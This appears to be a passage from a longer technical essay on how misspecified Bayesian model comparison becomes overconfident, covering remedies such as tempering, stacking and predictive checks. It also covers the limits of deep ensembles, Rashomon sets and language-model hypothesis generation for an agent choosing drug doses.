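Suppose an agent has only two models of a fair coin, which put the probability of heads at 0.6 and 0.4, and it starts with equal odds on each. Every flip moves the log odds by 0.405, towards the 0.6 model for heads and towards the 0.4 model for tails. These steps average zero, but they usually don't cancel exactly. After n flips, the standard deviation of the log odds is 0.405 × √n, which is about 12.8 for 1,000 flips. To be 99% sure of one model, the agent needs log odds beyond ln 99 ≈ 4.6 in either direction, and a lead of 12 heads or 12 tails is enough. With 506 heads and 494 tails, the odds are 1.5^12, or about 130 to 1, in favour of the 0.6 model.

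| Flips | Standard deviation of the log odds | Chance of being over 99% sure of one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.8 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 40.5 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 128 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 405 | 99% |

More data make the agent more confident, even though the data favour neither model on average. By contrast, the odds between models A and B never change.

The data also make the agent's predictions worse. At first it averages the two candidvalues, 0.4 and 0.6, and gives heads a 50% chance, which is correct for this fair coin. After 506 heads in 1,000 flips, it puts the chance of heads at almost 60%, and would pay nearly 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and is worth 50 cents.

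A worst-case rule can fail in the same way. Suppose heads is harmful and a guardrail reports the highest risk under any model whose posterior is at least α. The log odds eventually pass every limit in both directions, so however small α is, the posterior of the 0.6 model will at some point fall below it. The guardrail then reports a risk of 40% when the real risk is 50%. If the true model were among the candidates, the designers could have kept the chance of ever excluding it below 5% by choosing a small enough α.

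If one model is slightly closer to the truth, the agent eventually settles on it, but this may take a lot of data. Yang and Zhu replaced 0.4 with 0.42, which is closer to the true value of 0.5 than 0.6 is. After 1,000 flips, the agent is still more than 99% sure of the worse model in 14.8% of cases. The rate of this mistake doesn't fall to 1% until about 11,600 flips.

### Evolutionary trees, economies and brains

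Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why Bayesian programs that use DNA to infer how closely species are related often give one family tree a probability of nearly 100%. The first such analysis, in 1996, gave its tree of five ape species a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 positions in the DNA. Different assumptions sometimes lead to conflicting trees with equally high probabilities.

Each candidate consists of a tree and a rule for how DNA changes. The rule is always a simplification, so every candidate is wrong, and rival trees can be almost equally wrong, like the two coin models. To test this, Yang and Zhu simulated four species that split from a common ancestor all at once, so none of the three possible trees, each of which pairs the species differently, was correct. They simulated some DNA positions changing faster than others, but the analysis assumed a single rate. With long sequences,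 the analysis tended to give nearly all the probability to one tree, and each tree was favored about a third of the time.

They then simulated species with a true pairing that was hard to detect. With 10,000 positions, the analysis gave the true tree a probability below 1% in 25% of datasets, and gave a wrong tree more than 99% in 16.6%. The evidence is against another possible explanation for the overconfidence in real studies, that neighbouring positions influence each other and so carry less information than the programs assume. This should affect genes more than the DNA between them, but the opposite appears to be true.

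Some unstable probabilities are less harmful. Suppose that in one model a weighing scale reads too low by some unknown amount, and in another it reads too high. If the scale is accurate, the first model's posterior probability can be anywhere between 0 and 1, however many weighings there are. But the estimated error will be close to zero in both models, so it hardly matters which one the agent uses.

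Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found signs of the same problem in two well-known studies. The first compared nine versions of a model of the economy, of a kind that central banks use, and gave one version a probability of 0.99, though the original researchers carried on with a version whose probability was 0.01. Oelrich and colleagues created 1,000 alternative datasets by resampling blocks of the original data. In 35% of them, a single version again got a probability above 0.99, but it was not always the same one, and five different versions did so across the datasets.

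The second study used brain scans to find where signals enter a network of three regions when people listen to speech. It put the probability that they enter at one particular region at 1.00, to two decimal places. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 participants, a noticeable share of the samples conclusively supported a different region. Resampling only imitates new data, and it works less well for a single economic history than for separate people. Still, a probability of 1.00 is too high for a result that reverses when a few participants change.

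They also showed mathematically that the odds between two regression models swing most from sample to sample when the models' best predictions are far apart, when each is flexible in ways the other is not, and when they underestimate the noise. The coin example shows the effect of distance: with models of 0.3 and 0.7, each toss would move the log odds by 0.847 instead of 0.405. Reporting a few clearly different mechanisms, as McCormick suggests, is a good way to show the range of possibilities, but any posterior probabilities given for them may therefore be badly overconfident.

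### When the closest model loses

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a case in which Bayesian inference moved away from the best candidate as data was added. They placed half the points, chosen by coin toss, exactly at x = 0, y = 0. The others had a random x between −1 and 1, and a y that was pure noise around zero. The candidates were polynomials ranging from a flat line to degree 50, and all of them assumed the same amount of noise everywhere.

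The flat line at zero predicts y best, and it had substantial prior probability. But in experiments of this type, the posterior moved to increasingly complex models as the data grew, and predictions got worse. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the noiseless points, the ordinary method worked well.

The noiseless points violate the assumption of equal noise, even though they look like the easiest ones to fit. No single candidate can make narrow predictions at zero and wide ones elsewhere. A mixture of wiggly curves can come closer to doing this, because the curves can lie close together near zero and spread out away from it. The mixture therefore gives the data a higher probability than the flat line does, even though its average curve predicts y less accurately. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how often this happens with real data.

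### Giving the data less weight

The most thorough remedy is to replace the short list with a larger model that includes the candidates as special cases. If the agent allows the coin any chance of heads from 0 to 1, then after seeing 506 heads in 1,000 flips it will estimate that chance at about 0.506, give or take 0.016. For an economy or a brain, building such a model can take a lot of work and computing time.

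A cheaper remedy is a tempered posterior, which raises the probability of the data to a power w:

P(M | data) ∝ P(data | M)^w × P(M)

Ordinary Bayesian updating has w = 1, and an agent with w = 0 ignores the data. With w = 0.4, the odds of 130 to 1 in the coin example fall to 7 to 1. But a fixed w only delays overconfidence. After 6,250 flips, an agent with w = 0.4 is as likely to be overconfident as an ordinary Bayesian agent is after 1,000.

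Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, sets w according to how well the resulting posterior predicts each observation from the earlier ones. In one of their curve-fitting examples, it set w to about 0.4 and predicted much better than the standard method. When the model was correct, it predicted almost as well as the standard method. Jewson's *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) reviews other ways to set w and notes that a single value generally can't correct the uncertainty about every quantity in a model. Jewson also notes that more data usually reduce the influence of a bad prior but generally don't fix a wrong model.

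### Choosing weights by predictive score

Stacking does not ask which model is true. It looks for the blend of models that best predicts each observation from all the others. Yao and colleagues choose weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none negative and adding up to 1, that maximise

(1/n) × Σᵢ log( Σₖ wₖ × P(yᵢ | the other data, model k) )

For the coin, putting weight w on the 0.6 model gives a predicted chance of heads of 0.4 + 0.2w. The score is highest when this equals the observed share of heads, 0.506, so w is 0.53. Stacking therefore predicts a 50.6% chance of heads, while averaging predicts almost 60%.

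Yao and colleagues tested stacking against averaging on measurements from a bell curve with a mean of 3.4. The eight candidates were bell curves of the same width, with means from 1 to 8. Averaging settled on the curve with a mean of 3. Stacking used a blend of curves and predicted better, except with very few measurements. The blend is still only an approximation, because mixing 60% of the curve at 3 with 40% of the curve at 4 gives the right mean but a variance of 1.24 instead of 1.

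Adding copies of the curve at 4 to the list shifted averaging's weight towards 4, because each copy had its own share of the prior. Stacking was unaffected, which is useful for an AI scientist whose language model proposes the same idea several times in slightly different words.

Exact stacking can be slow because it refits every model once for each observation, though there are good approximations. Stacking can also be unstable when data are scarce. A more basic limitation is that its weights are not probabilities. The 53% for the coin is not the chance that the 0.6 model is true, so an agent can't use it to calculate what it would gain by learning which model is true. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) shows that stacking approaches the best Bayesian prediction in the complete case, but the proof doesn't apply to the open case.

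Choi and colleagues keep the models separate and estimate the difference between their average scores. With 506 heads, the 0.6 model leads by about 0.005 per flip, with a standard error of 0.013, so neither model is clearly better. Their method then picks the simplest model whose score is probably within a chosen tolerance of the best. They show why this is useful by modeling the distribution of 4,215 galaxy speeds as a sum of bell curves. Standard methods select more curves as the sample grows, without showing how much the extra curves improve the fit.

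### Testing the whole list

None of these remedies requires the agent to notice that something is wrong. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2011), Gelman and Shalizi recommend predictive checks, in which an analyst simulates new data from a fitted model and compares them with the real data. For some feature T of the data, the analyst calculates

p = P(T(simulated data) ≥ T(real data))

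A very small p means the model would rarely produce data like these. The 0.6 model predicts about 400 tails in 1,000 flips, and its chance of producing the observed 494 or more is about one in a billion. The 0.4 model fails a similar check on heads. So a simple check rejects both models, even though the posterior gives one of them a probability of 99%.

Gelman used such checks to study how income affects voting in the United States. His first model allowed some states to be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs showed that this model did not fit the data. He then used a model with a separate income effect for each state, without ever calculating the probability that either model was true. In the second model, rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

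The analyst chooses what to check, and a badly wrong model can pass an undemanding check. With enough data, any social science model will fail some check, so the analyst must also judge which failures matter. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) offers a more automatic warning by comparing the ordinary posterior with one designed to predict well. In a test that mapped the speed of seismic waves underground, the two posteriors nearly matched when the model had the correct sensor positions and differed clearly when it did not.

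### Reserving probability for "none of these"

An agent could also reserve some probability for models it has not thought of. To update this probability, it needs to know how likely the data would be if none of its models were true, but "none of these" makes no definite prediction. Suppose the agent reserves 1% and assumes that an unknown model could produce any number of heads from 0 to 1,000 with equal probability. After 506 heads, the odds favor "none of these" by about 55,000 to 1. This result is sensible, but it depends on treating the unknown as a specific model. Gelman and Shalizi warn that adding such a hypothesis can change the posterior substantially.

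Choosing an action is harder still, because the agent also needs a payoff for the unknown. Suppose it reserves 5% in the dose example and divides the rest between A and B in the ratio 9 to 1. If v is the average payoff of dose 8 under the unknown models, then dose 8 is worth

0.855 × 8 − 0.095 × 20 + 0.05v = 4.94 + 0.05v

According to the records, dose 5 is worth 5, so dose 8 is better only if v is above 1.2. Nothing in the low-dose records indicates what v is.

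The other remedies don't break the tie between A and B either, because they all score models on the data at hand. Tempering leaves the likelihood ratio at 1. Stacking gives the same score to every way of dividing weight between the two. A program may print a split of, say, 80% and 20%, but that may only reflect where its search began. If A passes a predictive check on the low-dose records, B passes it too. These methods can protect the agent from false confidence about doses 0 to 5, but they can't help it choose between 5 and 8.

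### Whether a rich enough language contains the truth

Some Bayesians reply that the problem comes from short lists of theories. If the agent considers every theory that a computer program can express, as in Solomonoff's prior, the set contains the truth as long as the world follows some computable rule. Gelman and Shalizi point out that a Bayesian agent can come to know the truth only if it already partly believes it. Solomonoff's prior gives every computable theory some initial probability, which restores many of the guarantees.

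But an agent may never consider a theory that it can express. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 strings of up to 100 bits, which is roughly a dozen characters of text. A machine that checked a billion billion of them per second would need about 80,000 years, and some of the strings are programs that would never finish running. So even an agent with a universal language can examine only a tiny selection of theories, and its posterior covers only that selection. Its list of candidates can be as incomplete as a human scientist's.

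A larger language also contains more models that fit the data equally well, including A, B, C and endless variants in which the drug turns toxic at dose 7.5 or 7.9. The agent's uncertainty then better reflects what it doesn't know, but it still has to rely on its prior to choose between these models.

Dennis Lindley gave a more modest answer in a discussion that *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces. He said that a posterior applies only to the hypotheses people have suggested so far, and that if somebody thinks of a brilliant new one tomorrow, "of course we bring it in". *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) adds that the odds between the old models do not change when a new one arrives. This describes well how science proceeds, and the Model Discovery Agent does something similar when its laws fit badly. It helps less when an agent has to give an irreversible dose today and cannot wait for a better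 hypothesis.

Adding hypotheses after seeing the data also risks adding bad ones. After 1,000 flips, someone could propose that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence. This hypothesis gives the data a probability of 1, compared with 2^(−1,000) for a fair coin. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that an earlier scheme for adding hypotheses can fail to converge on the truth, because endless new hypotheses of this kind may keep overtaking the true one. The paper's repaired version restores a form of the convergence guarantee by giving a new hypothesis no advantage for data that arrived before it. However, this rule also denies credit for some real achievements. General relativity, for example, would have gained nothing from explaining Mercury's orbit, because the measurements came before the theory.

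### Estimating how often the truth is missing

No experiment can prove that a list of hypotheses is complete, but researchers can measure how often similar lists have been incomplete. The designers of a simulated world know the true model and can check whether it was ever among the system's hypotheses. The invented worlds that Albert explored had some rules that no language model found. For real science, researchers could give a system only the evidence available at some past date and see whether it lists the theory that later succeeded, but they would have to make sure the theory was not in its training data.

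*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) argues that science may eventually gather evidence that a field has no plausible alternatives left. A long run of new experiments that the existing candidate models predicted well would be such evidence, especially if the experiments were chosen at random or designed to break the models.

The agent could also use such a record to set the reserved probability. Suppose that for 6 of the last 20 drugs, the model that eventually proved right was missing from the agent's original list. The agent could then reserve about 30% for "none of these", and dose 8 would be the better choice only if v were above about 4.5. The agent could make a first estimate of v from the results of those six drugs at high doses.

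## Whether ensembles and language models capture the real range of rivals

The agent in the dose example started with models A and B. A real agent has to produce its own rival models, usually by training several networks or by asking a language model for hypotheses. If the method returns ten versions of model A, then averaging, the worst-case rule and minimax regret all choose dose 8. If the agent scores experiments by how much the models disagree, it will find no experiment on which they do.

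### How a deep ensemble works

The most common method is the deep ensemble. Developers train several networks of the same design on the same data. According to *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), the members differ in their random starting weights and in the order in which they see the data, so they may settle on different solutions. The average of their predictions serves as the forecast, and their spread as the estimate of uncertainty. For a world model with M members, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the disagreement about taking action a in state s as

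u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

where f_m is member m's prediction of the next state and μ is the average prediction.

This formula does not compare the new situation with the training data. The spread increases on unfamiliar inputs only if the members happen to respond differently to them. Suppose model B is true, and all ten members overestimate the benefit of dose 8 by about 28 units, with individual variation of about 2 units around that error. The spread is then about 2, although the average is wrong by about 28. Training a hundred members would measure the spread more precisely but would not reduce the error they share.

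An ensemble's members are likely to share errors because they have the same data, design and training procedure. Many common networks extend a trend in a nearly straight line beyond their data, so most members would predict that the benefit keeps rising past dose 5, as model A does. Planning makes this worse because a planner searches for the action with the best predicted result, so it tends to find actions whose results the whole ensemble overestimates.

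### Disagreement as a warning sign

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested an ensemble of three networks that predict how a T-shaped block moves when a simulated robot pushes it. Under ordinary conditions, the networks' disagreement was a fair guide to the size of their error one step ahead (correlation 0.56). Khan and Šiljak then changed the physics partway through a run and compared the result with an otherwise identical run.

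| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 times as large | 0.77 times as large |
| Much more friction between robot and block | 1.45 times | 1.07 times |
| A sudden shove that the networks could not foresee | 11.2 times | 1.00 times |

An alarm went off in 5% of ordinary runs but only 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

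The networks received the robot's velocity as numbers and made little use of how the block had responded to earlier pushes, which was the only evidence that the floor had changed. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble would help. Comparing each prediction with the next camera image worked better, because the prediction error roughly doubled on the slippery floor, but this comparison is possible only after the robot has acted. Their ensemble was small, and each member was trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original system, though they also checked the main explanation on the original network.

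Ensemble disagreement can also miss errors in the long imagined sequences that planners use. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the type of world model behind the Dreamer agents, which learn partly from imagined experience. When a sequence began in an unfamiliar state, the model tended to drift back towards familiar ones. The ensemble's predictions for those states agreed, even though the real system would have gone elsewhere. If the familiar states were also rewarding, the model predicted too much reward.

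In other tests, disagreement was most useful close to the training data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 for behaviour like that in training and 0.027 for random actions. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a robot model whose ranges should have contained the true result about 68% of the time. After 100 steps, they contained it 15% of the time, even when the ensemble's members were trained separately. The original ensemble, whose members shared part of their network, was about twice as overconfident.

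Ensembles can avoid these failures. Chemists often use neural networks to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) found that most of the reference values for diamond lay outside the ensembles' ranges. But *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) described an ensemble built on the assumption that no single model fits all the data. This ensemble captured the distribution of errors very well.

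Disagreement also leaves out any uncertainty that the members share. If every member predicts a 50% chance that a patient will recover, their disagreement is zero, even though each prediction is as uncertain as possible. The entropy of their average prediction includes both kinds of uncertainty, because it equals the members' average entropy plus their disagreement.

Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated reviewers who could check only 10% of a classifier's decisions. The share of errors the reviewers caught was 13 to 65 percentage points lower when decisions were ranked by disagreement alone than when they were ranked by this entropy. But the entropy is low when all the members are confidently wrong, so it would not reveal a shared belief in model A.

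### When an accurate posterior makes predictions worse

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, sampled the posterior properly instead of training a handful of networks. Their method was highly accurate but slow, taking hours on eight specialised processors even for small networks. On unfamiliar inputs, the resulting average still often did worse than a single ordinary network.

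A set of handwritten digits shows why. The pixels in the corners are black in every training image, so their value is always 0.

1. A neuron in the first layer multiplies each pixel x by a weight w, adds the results and replaces a negative total with 0: output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).
2. If x₂ is a corner pixel, w₂x₂ is 0 in every training image, whatever the value of w₂. All values of w₂ therefore give the data the same probability.
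3. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for w₂ is the same as its prior, typically a bell curve around 0. Each network sampled from the posterior has a random value of w₂.
4. If noise then brightens the corner of a new image, each sampled network multiplies the noise by its own random weight and passes the result on to later layers.

Averaging the networks does not cancel these random contributions. In a linear model it would, because positive and negative ones balance. But the neuron turns negative totals into 0, so only the positive ones remain. If w₂ has a standard deviation of 1, x₂ is 10 and the other terms add up to 0, the neuron's average output rises from 0 to about 4.

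Ordinary training searches for the single most probable set of weights. The prior for w₂ peaks at 0 and the data don't constrain w₂, so the trained network has w₂ near 0 and ignores the corner. In practice, w₂ ends up near 0 because developers regularise the network by adding a penalty for large weights. Without the penalty, w₂ would stay at its random starting value. The same problem occurs whenever some weighted sum of the inputs never varies in training, for example if two inputs always add up to 1.

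On ordinary photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, a Bayesian network's accuracy was more than 5 percentage points higher than that of a single regularised network. But on the most heavily pixelated versions, the Bayesian network scored 44% and the single network 69%. On digits with artificial fog or changed brightness, one of the Bayesian networks did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90%.

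The Bayesian samples faithfully represented the uncertainty about w₂, since the training images contain no information about it. Their predictions got worse because the prior allowed a corner pixel to matter as much as any other, which is implausible to anyone who has seen the digits. Izmailov and colleagues designed a prior that keeps weights small in directions along which the training inputs barely vary. With this prior, the Bayesian networks were competitive with deep ensembles on many of the tests, but they still did worse than the single network on photographs with altered contrast.

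Deep ensembles avoid the problem because every member is a regularised network that ignores the corner. This is right when the input is only noise, but could be dangerous when it affects the outcome. Suppose the input that is always 0 in the training data records whether a patient takes a second drug, which makes the first one toxic. When the first patient taking both drugs arrives, every member ignores the entry, and the ensemble makes a confident, unanimous prediction. The Bayesian samples would disagree, which would be a useful warning.

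### Training models to differ

If ordinary training produces near-copies, developers can reward the ensemble's members for being different. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad demonstrated this in *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), using collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In the training data, any one of the four was enough to give the correct label. A network trained in the usual way relied on a few pixels of the handwritten digit, the easiest clue. It was 99.8% accurate when only that digit matched the label, but only 50% accurate, the level of chance, when only the house number or the vehicle did.

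Their method trains several networks together and compares their input gradients, which measure how much a prediction changes when each pixel changes. For two networks with gradients g₁ and g₂, the penalty is

cos²(angle between g₁ and g₂)

The penalty is 1 if both networks rely on the same pixels in the same way, and 0 if they rely on entirely different ones. This penalty alone was not enough, because networks could keep it low by reacting to individual pixels that never vary alone in real images. A second penalty therefore keeps each network sensitive only to changes that occur in natural images. The method learns these changes from unlabelled examples.

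With eight networks and some further training, the best network for each kind of picture averaged 84.8%. Ordinary training reached 62.5%, and networks trained directly on the test conditions reached 85.5%. Without the second penalty, one version needed 128 networks to reach 79.2%. On tissue samples from a hospital not used in training, the best model detected tumours with 82.5% accuracy, up from 68.4%.

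These scores apply only if somebody already knows which network to pick. The method made some networks better at the new hospital and others worse, and their accuracy at the original hospitals did not show which were which. But labels for fewer than 1,000 images from the new hospital would have been enough to rank them almost perfectly. The method's memory use grows in proportion to the number of networks, and the method also needs unlabelled images that resemble those it will be used on.

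Two methods from about the same time, Yoonho Lee and colleagues' DivDis and Matteo Pagliardini and colleagues' D-BAT, train models to give different answers on unlabelled examples from new conditions. Teney and colleagues point out that each method trained only two models, which is too few for the four clues in the collages. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an iterative method that found additional clues without task-specific information.

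In the dose problem, an agent could train two networks to fit the records up to dose 5 and differ as much as possible at dose 8. It would probably find something like model B, but it could equally find a model in which dose 8 is worth minus a million, since that model also fits the low-dose records. Someone has to specify which differences are plausible, as the second penalty does for images.

### Listing every near-best model

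For simple kinds of model, a program can list the whole Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given kind whose score is within a chosen margin of the best. The set is named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime.

Most of this work uses decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. The search is enormous, since with 20 features there are about 8.4 × 10^18 trees up to four questions deep. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents an exact method that lists trees from best to worst and can stop early. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, offer a much faster approximation. PRAXIS scores a tree by

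errors on the training data + γ × number of final branches

where γ is a penalty for complexity. Before it explores a question, it uses a quick method to build a good tree for each of the two resulting groups. If the two scores together exceed the limit, it skips that question.

PRAXIS returns only trees that belong to the set, though it may miss some. Where an exact list was available, it found at least 98% of the trees on average. On records of customers leaving a company, PRAXIS took 35 seconds and SORTeD took nearly 35 hours. On four large datasets, Heile and colleagues retrained a fast tree-building program on random resamples of the data for as long as PRAXIS ran. Retraining found a small fraction of the set at best, which suggests that it is a poor way to explore the alternatives even among small trees.

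The margin also has to be wide enough, because one much smaller than the noise in the scores would exclude good models by chance. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examined networks whose scores were too close to separate statistically. On one set of breast ultrasound images, their measured accuracy still differed by up to 16%, and those that did better on validation data often did worse on the test data.

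Even a complete list of the trees that fit the data can omit the rival that matters. PRAXIS skips any split that puts all the patients on the same side, so with records that stop at dose 5, no tree can split on whether the dose is above 5. Every tree in the Rashomon set would therefore value dose 8 the same as dose 5, which is wrong under both model A and model B.

Researchers have extended the approach to additive models, risk scores and, in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), a class of image classifiers. For neural networks in general, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that computing the exact set is usually infeasible. However, an agent may not need the whole set, because bounding an action's payoff takes only the near-best models that predict the highest and lowest payoffs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the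 Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that find the extremes of a Rashomon set without listing every model in it.

### Asking several language models

Language models can propose kinds of model that no training run would produce, such as one in which a substance is toxic only above a threshold. But different language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

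Yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice, but the figure suggests using a group of models to collect possible answers instead of voting on one. A vote discards a minority answer even when it is correct, whereas an agent that keeps every answer can look for evidence to decide between them.

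### HypoSpace

In most scientific problems, nobody knows how many valid hypotheses there are. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents three kinds of puzzle for which a program can list every valid hypothesis.

- Causal graphs: the model learns which variables change when someone disturbs a given one, and proposes graphs that fit. If disturbing X changes Y and Z, and disturbing Y changes only Z, then X → Y → Z fits, with or without a direct arrow from X to Z. The two graphs disagree about what X does when someone holds Y fixed.
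- Stacks of blocks: the model learns which squares of a grid look occupied from above. If three squares are occupied and each stack may be one to three blocks high, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possibilities.
- Boolean rules: the model learns a few results of combining two yes-or-no traits, and proposes logical formulas that produce them.

The model makes as many proposals as there are valid hypotheses. Validity is the share of proposals that fit the data, uniqueness is the share that do not repeat an earlier one, and recovery is the share of the valid hypotheses that the model finds. Suppose there are ten valid hypotheses, so the model makes ten proposals. Nine are valid but include only five different hypotheses, and the tenth is new but wrong. The model's validity is 90%, its uniqueness 60% and its recovery 50%.

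The table gives recovery for the seven models, which date from May 2024 to August 2025. Chen and colleagues tested only the three strongest on the larger sets.

| Model | Causal graphs, six variables | 160 valid causal graphs | 27 valid stacks | 125 valid stacks | Hardest Boolean rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 71.2% | 98.8% | 75.2% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 72.4% | 95.1% | 64.8% | 47.4% |
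| Grok-4 | 99.8% | 57.7% | 99.8% | 79.2% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5% | – | 85.2% | – | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1% | – | 48.7% | – | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | – | 14.3% | – | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.3% | – | 6.0% | – | 11.0% |

On the two larger sets, all three models made only valid proposals, so they would have scored perfectly on a test of correctness alone. They missed hypotheses because they repeated earlier proposals.

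Chen and colleagues explain the repetition with a calculation. If a model proposes a given hypothesis with probability p each time, the chance that it appears at least once in N independent proposals is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A hypothesis with a probability of one in a million needs about 700,000 proposals for an even chance of appearing. If ten hypotheses account for 99% of the probability, 100 proposals contain at most 11 different hypotheses on average.

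In the larger tests, by the same formula, a sampler that chose evenly and independently among 160 valid graphs would find about 63% of them in 160 tries. GPT-5 and Gemini did better than that, and Grok-4 did slightly worse. The models were shown their earlier proposals and could have avoided repeats, so the results at this size are a shortfall, but a moderate one rather than the "pronounced mode collapse" that the paper describes.

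### Missed formulas and missed mechanisms

On the Boolean rules, the models showed a clearer bias toward simple formulas. No model found any of the valid formulas with four or five operations in the hardest setting, and at least 96% of every model's valid proposals were simpler than that. Allowing three times as many proposals changed recovery by −1.4 points for GPT-4o, +1.8 for Claude and −9.9 for Gemini. Asking for formulas of each length in turn helped Grok-4 find 17% of the complex ones. This raised overall recovery for four of the seven models but lowered it for the other three, including DeepSeek-R1, which fell from 25.6% to 6.4%.

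Forcing hypotheses to differ can also make results worse. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) used a language model's hypotheses to match facts in tables to standard concepts. Four ordinary samples led to the right concept for 73.5% of facts, but two methods that forced the hypotheses to differ did so for only 66% and 68%, because each hypothesis was worse.

Many of the missing formulas would make no difference to an agent. Two yes-or-no inputs allow only 16 different functions, but HypoSpace removes only some kinds of equivalent formula. It counts "X" and "X and (X or Y)" as two hypotheses, although they give the same result in every case. A model with low recovery might therefore have found every possible prediction, and the paper's scores do not show whether it did. Missing a causal graph or a stack of blocks is more serious, because these differ in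 ways an experiment could reveal.

Chen and colleagues also used real data on six yeast genes that help move material inside the cell. Biologists had recorded whether cells survived losing each gene alone and losing each of seven pairs. The paper describes more than 100 hypotheses that fit these observations, with fewer remaining as results from more pairs are added. One lethal pair ruled out far more hypotheses than any other. GPT-5 and Grok-4 recovered 100% of the valid hypotheses, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini recovered 85.7%, and the other three models proposed none that fit. All these scores are multiples of one seventh, so the models were probably tested on a set of about seven valid hypotheses, not 100. The strongest models did well, but the test provides little evidence of how they handle a large set of real hypotheses.

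Models have improved greatly since these tests, and an agent that writes programs could avoid the repetition. For example, a short program could check all 3,781,503 possible causal graphs on six variables. The difficulty remains where nobody can list the possibilities in advance. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) points out that scoring against a fixed list gives no credit for a well-supported hypothesis outside it. *Before the Action* (2026) therefore scores open-ended sets by their breadth and by how distinct their hypotheses are, though even a broad set can lack the one rival that would change a decision.

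### How to test whether the range is wide enough

A better measure for an agent would group the valid models by the action they recommend and count how many groups the system's list represents. The dose example has two groups, one for dose 8 and one for dose 5. A list with 50 versions of model A covers only one group, while a list with just A and B covers both. An agent that follows the worst-case rule also needs the models that predict the largest losses, so the measure should check for those too.

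Testers of a learned world model can change a mechanism without changing how things look, as Khan and Šiljak did with the floor. The testers should then check whether the system's range still contains the true result. If it doesn't, the range is too narrow for that kind of change, however well the system performed on ordinary data.

Researchers could run the same test outside a simulator by using past decisions. They could give the system only the low-dose results for drugs newer than its training data, including drugs that failed, and ask it to estimate a range for the payoff at a high dose whose effects are already known. If the true payoff falls within the range for all of 59 randomly chosen drugs, they can be 95% confident that the system's range misses the true payoff in fewer than 5% of such cases.

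A system could pass the test by always giving a very wide range, so researchers should also let an agent use the system's models to choose doses. They should then compare its average payoff with that of an agent that never exceeds the highest recorded dose.
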